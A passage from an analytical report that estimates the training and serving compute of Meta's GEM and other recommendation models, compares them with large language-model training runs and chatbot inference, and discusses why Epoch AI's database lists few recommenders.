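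| Peak FLOP/s per GPU | 1.18 × 10^15 | 2.25 × 10^15 | 4.5 × 10^15 | chip published, choice of peak assumed |
| MFU | 20% | 22.5% | 25% | published range |
| FLOP per day | 6.1 × 10^22 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 7.8 × 10^23 | calculated |
| FLOP in 30 days | 1.8 × 10^24 | 5.2 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^25 | duration assumed |
| FLOP in 365 days | 2.2 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^26 | duration assumed |

At the central rate, GEM would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 57 days.

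#### The number of GPUs

Meta wrote in its 2025 post that GEM's new training system used 16 times as many GPUs as before. This is a weak check on the GPU count because Meta did not give the starting number. Its recommendation jobs typically ran on 128 GPUs when it built its first large AI clusters. Starting from 128 would give 2,048 GPUs, and starting from 256 would give 4,096. Either total would fit the post's description of "thousands of GPUs".

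#### Which peak speed?

Meta's August post does not name the chip, but it reports that one of GEM's attention programs reached 1,145 TFLOP/s. A PyTorch blog post reports the same result and specifies Nvidia B200s, which each have a nominal peak of about 2,250 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic.

The chips in these tests were limited to 750 watts, which is lower than usual for a B200 and probably slowed them down. PyTorch describes 1,145 TFLOP/s as about 97% utilization of the chip's matrix-multiplication units, which implies a peak of about 1,180 TFLOP/s, roughly half the nominal one. If Meta calculated GEM's MFU from the lower peak, GEM does about half as much arithmetic as the central estimate assumes.

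The central estimate could also be too low because of number formats. GEM does some of its arithmetic in a 16-bit format and the rest in an 8-bit format, for which the chip's peak is twice as high. Meta does not say which peak it used to calculate MFU. If it used the 8-bit peak, the estimate should be doubled.

The speed of the attention program suggests that the high estimate is unlikely. The program reached 1,145 TFLOP/s in the forward pass but only 702 in the backward pass, which involves about twice as much arithmetic, so it averaged about 810 TFLOP/s at best over both passes. The high estimate requires an average of 1,125 TFLOP/s per chip over the whole model, including any time the chip spends waiting for data from other chips.

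Using 8-bit numbers made another attention program at least 1.3 times as fast in the forward pass and 1.5 times as fast in the backward pass. Even with such a gain, all of GEM would have to run about as fast as one of its best-optimized parts to reach the high value. The central estimate requires only about 510 TFLOP/s.

#### The fourfold increase

Meta also reports that GEM's "total training FLOPs" rose fourfold in 12 months, while its MFU doubled. Better utilization accounts for a factor of two, so the other factor of two must have come from more GPUs, faster GPUs or longer training. A B200 has about 2.3 times the peak 16-bit throughput of an H100, so replacing H100s with the same number of B200s would have been enough.

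Meta may mean a rate of arithmetic, although "total" would normally refer to an amount. The 23-fold increase in "effective training FLOPS" reported in the 2025 post is clearly a rate, because 16 times as many GPUs with 1.43 times the MFU do about 23 times as much arithmetic per second. Neither multiple can be converted into a total amount of arithmetic without a starting figure, which Meta has not published.

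#### How long does GEM train?

Training time is the least certain part of the estimate. Meta updates GEM through continuous online training, its version of streaming training. But Li and colleagues also refer to pre-training, which suggests a large initial run followed by smaller updates. If Meta used the whole cluster for 60 days and then a tenth of it for the rest of the year, the total would be about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of the central estimate for a year at full speed.

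Data may also run short before the year is over. At Kunlun's 465 billion FLOP per training sample, the cluster would process about 376 billion samples a day. According to Li and colleagues, 3.6 billion people use at least one of Meta's apps each day. If each saw 50 advertisements a day, which is only a guess, Meta would collect 180 billion new samples daily, about half of what the cluster could process.

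New data alone would keep the cluster busy all year only if the model used at least twice as much arithmetic per sample as Kunlun did in its published experiments. GEM may well use that much, since it has billions of dense parameters and some of the histories it processes contain tens of thousands of tokens.

A cluster also loses time to faults and restarts. Lee and colleagues report that "goodput", roughly the share of time a cluster spends making useful progress, was more than 85% in pre-training Meta's Muse Wonder language models. If GEM's MFU doesn't account for these interruptions and its goodput is 85%, the central estimate for a year falls from 6.4 × 10^25 to 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

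The table's highest total for a year is about 150 times its lowest total for a month. Epoch AI would probably label an estimate this uncertain "speculative". The extremes are unlikely, though, because each requires every input to be at the same end of its range.

### The largest language-model runs

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a useful reference point because the company published its size and training data. It is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

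6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Llama 3.1 used about 120 times GPT-3's training compute. Developers have since become more secretive. In a 2026 summary of its findings, Epoch AI still lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This is 13 times Llama 3.1's total and about 1,600 times GPT-3's.

Companies may have done larger runs in 2026 that nobody outside them can measure. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. If that trend continued after Grok 4, the largest run of mid-2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

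A disclosure by Anthropic suggests that many leading models are well below this trend. In December 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these included models that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had assumed far more compute.

The limit applies to all of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) divides training into pre-training on text and reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to do things such as solve science problems and write code. McCandlish clarified that the figure covered both stages, according to the LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

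The word "most" in Anthropic's statement allows for a few much larger models. In the discussion of that post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 might have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that a successor might take 1.5 × 10^27. These are one commenter's conjectures, but they are compatible with the statement.

Anthropic's disclosure is also a reason to doubt outside estimates for other companies. When a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI may infer a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. This method overestimates compute if the developer has found a way to get better scores from the same amount.

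Meta's Muse Wonder models would be the best comparison for GEM, because Meta trained both at about the same time, but it has not published their total training compute. Meta trained the Muse models on the first phase of the Prometheus cluster. If a Muse run used 100,000 GPUs as fast as GEM's and at the same MFU, it would do 25 times as much arithmetic per day as the central estimate for GEM. The real ratio could be higher, since language models usually have a higher MFU than recommenders.

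### Comparing a finished run with a year of training

The comparison with language models depends heavily on whether one counts a month or a year of GEM's training. The table shows GEM's central estimates as percentages or multiples of each language model's total.

| Language model | Training compute (FLOP) | GEM, 30 days | GEM, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.14 × 10^23 | 17 times | 200 times |
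| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 14% | 1.7 times |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | below 10^26 | more than 5% | more than 64% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10^26 | 1% | 13% |

Across the low and high estimates, Grok 4's total compute is about 20 to 270 times GEM's if GEM trains for a month, and about 2 to 22 times GEM's if it trains for a year. GEM stays below Grok 4 even with the most generous inputs. Whether GEM exceeds a typical Claude model depends mostly on how long Meta trains it on the whole cluster.

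A month of GEM's training is probably the better comparison with a single language-model run if Meta trains the model intensively at first and then keeps it up to date with less compute. If the cluster trains GEM at the same rate all year, a year makes more sense, but the fairest comparison is then with a year of language-model training, which can include several versions. A developer that trained three models of 10^26 FLOP each in a year would use 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and GEM would use about a fifth of that.

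Language-model runs have also been getting longer. According to Epoch AI, training time has contributed about a third of the growth in scale since 2018. A comparison with a fixed 30 days of GEM therefore favours newer language models partly because they train for longer.

Comparing rates avoids having to choose a time period. The central estimate of GEM's rate is about 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, eight times GPT-3's average training rate. Llama 3.1 ran on up to about 16,000 H100s at roughly 400 TFLOP/s each, or 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s in total, about three times GEM's rate. If Grok 4's training took 100 days, which is only an assumption, its average rate was nearly 30 times GEM's.

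GEM does not seem to be catching up with the frontier. Its fourfold growth in 12 months is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the yearly growth of frontier language models. If both trends continued, the gap would stay about the same or widen slowly.

### What "LLM scale" could mean

Meta uses the phrase "LLM scale" without defining it, and whether it is accurate depends on what one measures.

GEM has more parameters than GPT-3 or Llama 3.1, but trillions of them are in embedding tables and only billions are dense. If 5 billion are dense, the dense part is the size of a small language model, with one thirty-fifth of GPT-3's total parameters and about one eightieth of Llama 3.1's.

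The phrase fits the hardware better. GEM uses fewer chips than the 10,000 V100s that trained GPT-3, but a B200 has 18 times the nominal peak throughput of a V100. Meta's August post is mostly about training efficiently on thousands of GPUs, and several of its methods come from language-model training. For example, each GPU stores only part of the dense network and fetches the other parts from neighbouring GPUs shortly before using them. In its hardware and training methods, GEM resembles a large language-model run from a few years ago, although it is much smaller than the runs Prometheus can support.

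Arithmetic per token is harder to judge because Meta has not published it for GEM. The published Kunlun model uses 155 billion FLOP per sample in the forward pass, compared with 810 billion per token for Llama 3.1. If a sample includes a history of 1,000 events, Kunlun uses about 155 million FLOP per event, roughly one five-thousandth of what Llama 3.1 uses per token. GEM may be several times larger than the published Kunlun model but would have to be thousands of times larger to match Llama 3.1 on this measure.

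In a comparison of training runs, "LLM scale" most naturally refers to total compute. At the central rate, GEM would pass GPT-3's total in less than two days and Llama 3.1's in about seven months, but would need nearly eight years to reach Grok 4's. It would therefore reach LLM scale by 2020 standards within days, but by 2024 standards only if Meta trained it at close to full speed for much of a year.

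GEM was smaller when Meta first compared it to large language models in November 2025. If the later fourfold increase refers to the rate of computation, GEM was running at about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s in mid-2025 and would have taken about a week to match GPT-3's training compute. Meta's comparison was already reasonable for an older language model, but GEM was still far from the largest runs of 2025.

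Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one of the ten largest by training compute when it is released. A month of GEM training would almost certainly fall short, since many developers had trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. A year at the central rate might come close, depending on how much compute the undisclosed runs of 2026 used.

### What Meta would have to disclose

Most simply, Meta could publish GEM's training FLOP over a stated period, counting pre-training and later updates separately. It could also publish the GPU-hours and the peak speed it used to calculate MFU. Together with the published MFU, these would narrow the estimate to within about 12% either way, without revealing anything about the model's design.

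Knowing the GPU-hours would narrow the estimate the most. Assuming the run took a year instead of a month multiplies the total compute by 12, while the possible peak speeds differ by a factor of about four and the assumed GPU counts by less than three. The start and end dates of the last full-scale run would therefore remove more of the uncertainty than an exact GPU count.

Alternatively, Meta could publish the FLOP per sample and the number of samples, as Hou and colleagues did for Kunlun. Readers could then calculate GEM's compute without knowing peak speeds. They could also tell how much of it comes from a larger model and how much from more data, which they can't tell from hardware figures.

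## How does serving recommendations compare with answering prompts?

Answering a prompt takes far more arithmetic than filling a feed. A short reply from a mid-sized language model needs about 120 times as many FLOP as ranking 2,000 candidates with the newest MLPerf recommender. Language models probably do more arithmetic over a whole day too, because Google now processes roughly as many tokens as large platforms make predictions. The daily comparison is much less certain, because it depends on model sizes that the companies don't publish.

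### One candidate and one token

MLPerf has had three generations of recommender. DLRMv1 resembles Facebook's open-source DLRM and needs about 5 million FLOP per candidate. DLRMv2 adds three layers that combine inputs in more complex ways, which raises the compute to about 40 million FLOP. DLRMv3 instead processes a history of about 7,000 past interactions through five HSTU layers, the design from Meta's generative recommenders. MLCommons says it needs about 260 billion FLOP per candidate, 6,500 times as much as DLRMv2.

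If that were right, scoring one candidate would take more arithmetic than many language models need to produce a token. Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, which Nvidia ran in the MLPerf round of April 2026, has 22 billion active parameters and so needs about 44 GFLOP per token. Scoring one candidate would take as much arithmetic as producing six tokens with that model.

But 260 GFLOP is not really the cost of a candidate. MLCommons calculates it with this formula:

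FLOP = 2 × layers × (n² × d ÷ 2 + 4 × n × d² + 3 × n × d²)

Here n is the number of interactions in the history, and d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each one, which is 512. The first term is for attention, which compares each interaction with the ones before it. The second covers the four lists that each layer computes for every interaction before attention, and the third covers the processing afterwards. For five layers and a history of exactly 7,000 interactions, the formula gives:

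- attention: 125.4 billion FLOP
- calculations before attention: 73.4 billion
- calculations after attention: 55.1 billion
- total: 253.9 billion

The formula gives the compute needed to encode one person's history, which doesn't depend on the candidate. According to MLCommons, the model does this once per request and reuses the result for all 2,000 candidates, so each candidate's share is 260 billion ÷ 2,000, or 130 million FLOP.

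The candidate also has to go through the five layers. By the same method, this takes about 18 million FLOP for the layers' weights and 36 million for comparing the candidate with the 7,000 past interactions. Adding these 54 million to the shared compute gives about 184 million FLOP per candidate, which is 4.6 times DLRMv2's compute. The 6,500-fold increase would apply only to a request with a single candidate.

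The true increase may be more than 4.6-fold. Attention involves two large multiplications, one to compare the interactions and one to combine them, and the formula seems to count only one. Counting both gives about 280 million FLOP per candidate, or seven times as many as DLRMv2 uses.

The benchmark's measured speed confirms that the model shares the work of processing the history across candidates. MLCommons ran its reference program on a single H100 at 300 requests per second. If every candidate took 260 GFLOP, the chip would have had to run at about 160 times its peak 16-bit rate. With a shared history, it needed only about 11% of that peak.

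| Benchmark model | Published FLOP per candidate | FLOP with a shared history | Candidates per 22B-model token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLRMv1 | 5 million | – | 8,800 |
| DLRMv2 | 40 million | – | 1,100 |
| DLRMv3 | 260 billion | 184 million | 240 |

### How candidates share a history

Sharing computation across items is easiest in retrieval. The model can turn a person's history into one list of numbers, and the system then searches for items with similar lists. The model encodes the history only once, regardless of the number of items.

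Ranking is harder because ranking models work better when they can compare a candidate with individual past actions at an early stage. For example, an advertisement for running shoes might be more relevant to someone who clicked on a post about a marathon last week. The simplest method is to add the candidate to the end of the history and run the whole sequence through the model, but doing this separately for 2,000 candidates would repeat almost all the work 2,000 times.

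Zhai and colleagues avoid reprocessing the history for every candidate with a method called M-FALCON, which puts a group of candidates after the history and processes them together in one pass. An attention mask, which controls what each entry can draw on, lets every candidate use the history but not the other candidates, so each gets the same score as it would have alone.

For a history of n interactions and a group of b candidates, M-FALCON reduces the number of attention comparisons from b × n² to (n + b)². With 7,000 interactions and 500 candidates, the number falls from 24.5 billion to 56 million, a factor of about 435. If there are too many candidates for one group, the system can reuse the intermediate results for the history, called keys and values, for the next group.

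Zhai and colleagues tested M-FALCON with a generative recommender that they describe as 285 times more complex than Meta's production DLRM. On the same inference budget, the generative recommender processed 1.5 times as many requests as the DLRM when each request had 1,024 candidates, and 2.48 times as many when each had 16,384. The advantage grew because the computation for each user history was spread over more candidates.

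The 285-fold figure, like the 6,500-fold one, presumably leaves out the effect of sharing. If the new model really did 285 times as much arithmetic per candidate, running it 1.5 times as fast would take about 430 times as much arithmetic per second. Better utilization could not explain that increase, because even going from 3% to 100% of the hardware's peak would provide only 33 times as much.

### What a system can keep between requests

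Most of a person's history is the same the next time they open the app, so a system can also reuse keys and values between requests. MLCommons estimates that this would remove 80–90% of the repeated computation in DLRMv3.

The benchmark's synthetic users make an average of seven requests during the test and add about 100 interactions each time. The first request requires a full encoding, but each later one requires about 2% as much work, so the total falls by about 84%, which is within MLCommons' range of 80–90%. With a reduction in that range, the average compute would be 67–80 million FLOP per candidate, at most twice DLRMv2's.

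The drawback is memory. For a history of 7,000 interactions, the keys and values of all five layers take up about 72 megabytes in a 16-bit format. Storing them for a billion people would take 72 petabytes, so a company might store them only for people who used the app recently. It would also have to keep the stored results correct as histories changed.

Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes an arrangement for advertising that uses less compute. A large model processes each person's history in the background and stores a compact summary. When the person opens the app, a smaller model combines the summary with recent activity and the candidate advertisements. Because the large model doesn't take the advertisements as input, one summary works for all of them.

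This arrangement saves compute but loses some accuracy. The summary can be out of date, and the large model can't select the parts of the history most relevant to a particular advertisement. Meta found that the same extra compute improved predictions more in the smaller model, but that model has to finish within milliseconds. The large model runs in the background without that limit, so Meta can keep enlarging it. Its compute depends on how often Meta updates the summaries, so counting requests or candidates would not capture it.

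Language models reuse work too. When a model writes a reply, it keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens so it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. A company can also store the results for instructions that appear at the start of many prompts. But each new token depends on the tokens before it, so the model has to run once for each token it generates. A recommender can score its candidates all at once because none of them depends on the others.

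### Meta's Adaptive Ranking Model

Meta's Adaptive Ranking Model, described in March 2026, is the clearest example of a very large recommender that runs while a person waits. It ranks advertisements and has run on Instagram since the last quarter of 2025. Meta reports that the model raised conversions by 3% and the click-through rate by 5% among targeted users.

The model has on the order of a trillion parameters but responds in about 100 milliseconds. It processes a person's information once per request and shares it among the candidates inside the GPU, which also reduces memory traffic. Its MFU of 35% comes partly from merging small operations, as in Kunlun, and partly from using 8-bit numbers in layers that tolerate them.

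Meta compares the model's complexity, on the order of 10 GFLOP per token, with that of "top-tier" language models. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, a language model with about 5 billion active parameters would use the same amount. Qwen3-VL uses 44 GFLOP per token and Llama 3.1 405B uses 810, so the comparison fits only fairly small language models.

Meta also doesn't say what counts as a token in this model. It could be one past action, one candidate or a group of inputs. At 10 GFLOP per token, a request with 100 tokens would take 1 trillion FLOP, and one with 10,000 would take 100 trillion.

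The response time roughly limits how much compute a request can use. An H100 running at 35% MFU for the full 100 milliseconds would do about 35 trillion FLOP, as much as the 22-billion-parameter language model uses for 800 tokens. A request could use more by running on several chips at once, but most requests probably use much less. A chip normally works on many requests during those 100 milliseconds, and Meta matches the model's complexity to the person's situation, so some requests go to models that use less compute.

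### One feed request and one chatbot reply

Suppose a user sends a 500-token prompt to a language model with 22 billion active parameters and gets a 500-token reply. At 44 billion FLOP per token, the exchange takes 44 trillion FLOP. If the model instead writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, the exchange takes about 900 trillion FLOP. Both totals leave out attention, which would add more to the longer exchange.

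The table compares these replies with recommender requests for 2,000 candidates each. The last two columns show how many times as much arithmetic the replies take.

| Recommender | FLOP per request | Short reply | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLRMv2 | 0.08 trillion | 550 times | 11,000 times |
| DLRMv3, history mostly cached | about 0.15 trillion | 300 times | 6,000 times |
| DLRMv3, new history | 0.37 trillion | 120 times | 2,400 times |
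| Largest HSTU model that Zhai and colleagues tested | about 7.4 trillion | 6 times | 120 times |

A DLRMv3 request takes as much arithmetic as about eight tokens from the language model, less than a sentence. One short reply takes as much as about 120 feed refreshes.

Besides running a ranking model, a system serving a feed request has to retrieve and filter the candidates, and it may run separate models for posts and advertisements. If this extra work tripled the compute for the DLRMv3 request, a short reply from a language model would still take about 40 times as much.

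A recommendation request could take more compute than the short reply if a very large ranking model shared little work between candidates. The published version of Kunlun, Meta's advertising model, uses 155 GFLOP per sample. Scoring 2,000 candidates separately would therefore take 310 trillion FLOP, seven times as much as the short reply but a third as much as the long one. Meta would have good reason to share work between candidates or use the model for fewer of them, so this figure is better treated as an upper limit than as typical.

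The gap in chip time may differ from the gap in FLOP. At 300 requests per second, the reference version of DLRMv3 uses about 3.3 milliseconds of H100 time per request. The short exchange would take about 110 milliseconds at 40% MFU, or 33 times as long. At 10% MFU it would take 450 milliseconds, or about 135 times as long.

Language models can have a low MFU when they generate text. To generate a token for a single user, the chip must read all the active weights from memory, and it does only about 1 FLOP for each byte it reads. Processing many users' tokens together lets the chip do more computation per byte, but a company can't wait long to collect them. The chip can process a prompt more efficiently because all the prompt's tokens are available at the start.

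When MLCommons ran DLRMv3 on eight H100s, an average query took 60 milliseconds, but the GPUs were computing for only 26 of them. Moving data to the GPUs took another 15, and most of the rest was waiting. MLCommons describes the program as an unoptimized baseline, so a production system would probably do better.

### A day of predictions and a day of tokens

Companies rarely publish how many predictions they make. Hazelwood and colleagues reported in 2018 that Facebook made tens of trillions per day, and by 2020 the total was more than 200 trillion. Undated slides from a Meta keynote, which must be from 2022 or later, give the same figure. Snap (2025) reports more than a billion predictions per second, which would be more than 86 trillion per day if it sustained that rate all day.

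Snap's figure suggests that Meta now makes many more than 200 trillion predictions a day. Snap has hundreds of millions of users. If its predictions are spread across 500 million people, it makes about 170,000 per person each day. At that rate, Meta would make about 600 trillion a day for the 3.6 billion people who use its apps daily.

*I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026) reports that Google was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens per month in May 2026, or about 107 trillion per day. Google's APIs for outside developers were handling about 19 billion tokens per minute at that time, and *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they had reached nearly 32 billion by October. If all of the company's token traffic grew at the same rate, the total in October was about 180 trillion per day.

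The numbers of predictions and tokens are therefore similar, so the comparison depends mostly on the arithmetic per prediction and per token. The table multiplies each number by the corresponding arithmetic under low, central and high assumptions.

| Case | Number per day | FLOP each | FLOP per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's predictions, low (DLRMv1) | 200 trillion | 5 million | 1 × 10^21 |
| Meta's predictions, central (DLRMv3) | 200 trillion | 184 million | 3.7 × 10^22 |
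| Meta's predictions, high (largest HSTU) | 600 trillion | 3.7 billion | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Google's tokens, low (1 billion active parameters) | 107 trillion | 2 billion | 2.1 × 10^23 |
| Google's tokens, central (22 billion) | 107 trillion | 44 billion | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| Google's tokens, high (100 billion) | 180 trillion | 200 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 |

In the central case, Google's tokens take almost 130 times as much arithmetic in total as Meta's predictions. The totals would be equal if the average prediction took about 24 GFLOP, or if the average token went through a model with only about 170 million active parameters. But the ranges overlap. If Meta used the largest HSTU model for every prediction and Google used mostly tiny language models, Meta's total would be about ten times Google's.

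This lead would be recent. In May 2024, Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens per month. At 44 GFLOP per token, that is about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP per day, less than half of the central estimate for Meta's recommenders. A year later, Google was processing 480 trillion per month, which at the same rate would take about 19 times as much computation as the recommenders. Google could have overtaken Meta earlier or later than these figures suggest, because both companies' models changed in those years.

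Benchmark speeds also suggest that answering prompts takes more hardware than serving recommendations. Nvidia's DLRMv3 entry handled about 104,600 requests per second, or 18 trillion candidates per day, so eleven such systems could score 200 trillion per day. Processing Google's 107 trillion daily tokens would take about 500 systems like Nvidia's entry for DeepSeek-R1, an openly available language model, or 1,200 like its entry for GPT-OSS-120B, another such model. These ratios are rough because the entries may have used different numbers of chips. Google's count probably also includes input tokens, which take less compute to process than the output tokens that the benchmark measures.

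The central estimate for Meta could be wrong in either direction. It is too high if most predictions still come from light filtering models, as they did around 2020, but it looks too low for the size of Meta's fleet. Meta had roughly 830,000 H100 equivalents for its core business at the end of 2025, and 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP per day is only about 0.05% of the peak 16-bit output of those chips. The central estimate for Google's tokens is about 1.6% of the output of its whole AI fleet. Training, low MFU and spare capacity for busy hours explain part of the gap between Meta's estimate and its fleet's capacity, but Meta may also be running much larger models or making many more predictions than the published figures suggest.

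Advertising alone could bring Meta's serving compute much closer to Google's. Suppose each of Meta's 3.6 billion daily users triggered 20 advertising requests a day, which is only a guess, and each request took 100 milliseconds on an H100 at 35% MFU. Meta would need about 83,000 H100s running continuously, a tenth of its core-business capacity. They would do 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP per day, about half of the central estimate for all of Google's tokens.

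## Why do public databases of training compute list so few recommenders?

Epoch AI's database of AI models, the main public record of training compute, lists few recommenders, although its rules don't exclude them. *CPSC 573 Final Project* (Malik, 2026), a student's profile of the data as of March 2026, counted 21 entries out of 3,237 with recommendation as their only domain. The main reasons seem to be that Epoch AI searches mostly where language models turn up and that companies publish little about their recommenders. The gap hardly affects trends in the largest training runs, but it makes the database a poor guide to how companies use their AI chips.

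### What qualifies a model for an entry

The basic conditions for listing a model in Epoch AI's database are easy to meet. *Inclusion*, a section of the documentation, requires reliable evidence that the model exists and is relevant to machine learning. The model must learn from data, and someone must have trained it, not just described it. According to Epoch AI's *Records*, a paper or technical report is the preferred evidence, but an announcement post or news article is enough. The developer doesn't have to release the model.

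HSTU, Wukong and OneRec meet these conditions because their developers have published papers with experimental results. GEM also meets them because Meta has described it in several posts and a paper.

Epoch AI also labels some entries "notable". In late November 2026 the label applied to 1,128 of 3,731 models. A notable model meets at least one of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations (the bar used to be 1,000)
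- a training cost of more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than a million monthly active users
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark
- historical significance
- equal notability in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

| Criterion | GEM | HSTU |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | very unlikely | very unlikely |
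| Training cost | probably meets it | probably falls short |
| Monthly users | depends on whether indirect use counts | meets it |
| State of the art | hard to show | possible on public data |

Citations are a high bar for recent work. The median among entries with a citation count is 409, according to Malik.

The cost threshold is 1 per cent of the cost of the most expensive model in the database. In Malik's data that model cost about $388 million, so the threshold is $3.9 million. The central estimate for GEM assumes 4,000 GPUs, or 2.9 million GPU-hours in a month. A month of training would meet the threshold if each GPU cost more than about $1.35 an hour, which is likely for a chip as new as the B200. A year of training would meet it at 11 cents an hour. HSTU would take about 880,000 GPU-hours to match GPT-3's compute at a tenth of an H100's peak rate, so each GPU-hour would have to cost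 about $4.40 to meet the threshold.

HSTU easily meets the user criterion because Zhai and colleagues deployed it on a platform with billions of daily users. GEM is harder to judge because it helps choose the advertisements that billions of people see, but only through smaller models that learned from it. The criterion does not specify whether those people count as GEM's users, or even whether someone scrolling through a feed counts as a user of the model that ranks it. Staff could still add either model at their discretion.

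### The entries under recommendation

The 21 recommendation entries make up 0.7% of the models with a recorded domain. Language has 1,415 entries, biology 375, games 50 and robotics 39. Materials science, with 16, is one of the few listed fields with fewer entries than recommendation.

The true number of recommenders is probably somewhat higher. Malik counted each combination of labels separately, so a model like PLUM, which is both a language model and a recommender, might fall under a combined label. Malik left out 110 combinations that were too rare to list.

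In March 2026, 43% of all entries in the database had a training-compute figure. If recommenders were typical, about nine of the 21 would have one. Malik did not break this percentage down by domain or name the 21 models, so the profile does not show whether GEM, HSTU, Wukong and OneRec are among them. Epoch AI's downloadable spreadsheet names every entry, so readers can check it for a particular model.

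Some older recommenders were in the data. Our World in Data's *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems*, a chart that ran to June 2023, includes GroupLens, a 1990s system that recommended posts in online discussion groups. Our World in Data's *Datapoints used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* includes BellKor 2009, which came out of Netflix's public competition to predict film ratings. In 2021, when the dataset had 139 systems, the largest by parameter count was Facebook's 12-trillion-parameter DLRM.

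### Companies publish growth rates instead of totals

Companies typically describe their recommenders as Meta describes GEM, with growth multiples but no starting figure. Zhao (2021) similarly uses normalized values to chart the size of the datasets that Meta's recommenders train on and the bandwidth needed to load them. The paper reports that dataset size more than doubled and bandwidth more than quadrupled over two years, and that they run to exabytes and hundreds of terabits per second, but not how much data any one model used.

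In *Understanding Scaling Laws for Recommendation Models* (2022), Meta researchers Ardalani, Wu and colleagues measured how click prediction improves with model size, data and training compute. Meta could therefore report compute totals, but it has a commercial reason not to, because its advertising models bring in most of its revenue.

This secrecy can explain why a model has no training-compute figure, but not why it is missing from the database, since 62% of the models listed in November 2026 had no such figure. Disclosure also seems to be getting worse for AI models in general. Between March and November, the database grew by 494 models, while the number with a compute figure rose by only 50.

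Epoch AI does not need full disclosure to make an estimate. Its figure for GPT-4, which it labels "speculative", relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. It acknowledges that some developers reveal only that training took "months" or used "trillions" of data points. Meta's disclosures for GEM, "several thousand" GPUs and a figure for model FLOPs utilization (MFU), are about as informative. The published numbers for Wukong, Kunlun and PLUM are enough to estimate compute by simple multiplication.

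Epoch AI's interactive chart shows only models with a training compute estimate, so a recommender without one could be in the spreadsheet but go unseen by most visitors.

### Private data and the lack of shared benchmarks

Language-model developers run their models on the same public tests, so outsiders can rank them. But a company usually tests a recommender on its own users, against the model it would replace. A 3% rise in conversions on Instagram is a real improvement, but it doesn't show whether Meta's model is better than ByteDance's.

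Netflix released a large set of ratings for a competition in which teams tried to make the best predictions on the same data. The competition produced a clear winner, which is the kind of result a database can record. But recommenders now learn from behaviour histories that companies can't easily share.

The newest MLPerf benchmark doesn't supply the data missing from these databases, because MLCommons has all hardware makers run the same model and does not rank the recommenders that companies use.

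Epoch AI's rules allow evidence other than benchmarks. Epoch's staff count the weather model GraphCast as state of the art because its developers compared it with other models on a weather database that isn't itself a benchmark. For recommenders to qualify this way, someone would have to compare different companies' systems, which would require access to their data or models.

Without benchmarks, Epoch AI also can't infer a ranking model's training compute from its test scores, the way it sometimes does for language models.

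### Where Epoch AI looks for models

Benchmarks matter even more for how models come to Epoch AI's attention. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, describe a search for every model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. They checked:

- the top model on every benchmark with more than 100 results on Papers With Code, a website that linked research papers to their software
- models with at least a billion parameters on Papers With Code and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models
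- leaderboards for language models, including one on which people vote for the better of two chatbot replies
- news in 15 languages other than English, using search terms such as "chatbot", "trillion parameter" and "large AI model"
- posts from Anthropic, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI

Most of these sources would rarely include a private recommender, though a search for "trillion parameter" or the large models on Papers With Code might turn one up. The team reviewed some companies' posts, but not Meta's.

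Rahman and colleagues found 81 models above the threshold, none of which was a recommender. Sixty-nine were language models, five combined language and vision, and seven worked with sound, images or games. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that companies often keep commercial products secret, and cite security software and services for other businesses as examples.

The search may still have missed very little. By April 2024, HSTU was the only published recommender that could have passed 10^23 FLOP, and only if one counts a whole year of training. Wukong's largest run used about a sixth of 10^23 FLOP, and PLUM and GEM came later. The absence of recommenders from lists of the largest models was therefore mostly correct at the time, whatever the reason.

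Biology provides the best evidence that search effort matters. The database lists 18 times as many biology models as recommenders, though both are specialised. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), the full dataset includes models that Epoch's researchers found while investigating AI for biology. A similar investigation of recommendation would almost certainly add dozens of entries, though perhaps fewer than the biology project did, because biologists more often work with public data and publish their models.

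Epoch AI says in its documentation that its coverage is most thorough for language and vision models since 2018 and probably worse in more specialised fields. Gupta and colleagues noted a similar imbalance in the research literature, so a database that draws on highly cited papers will have it too.

### Streaming training and misleading parameter counts

Epoch AI's database could include recommenders that learn continuously, although their entries would be less precise. The database records training compute as one total and training time as one duration, and neither suits continuous training. However, it also has fields for a lower and an upper bound on training compute, which a few dozen entries use. Epoch AI could instead enter the compute up to a stated date, or record a published experiment with a fixed dataset, such as Wukong's.

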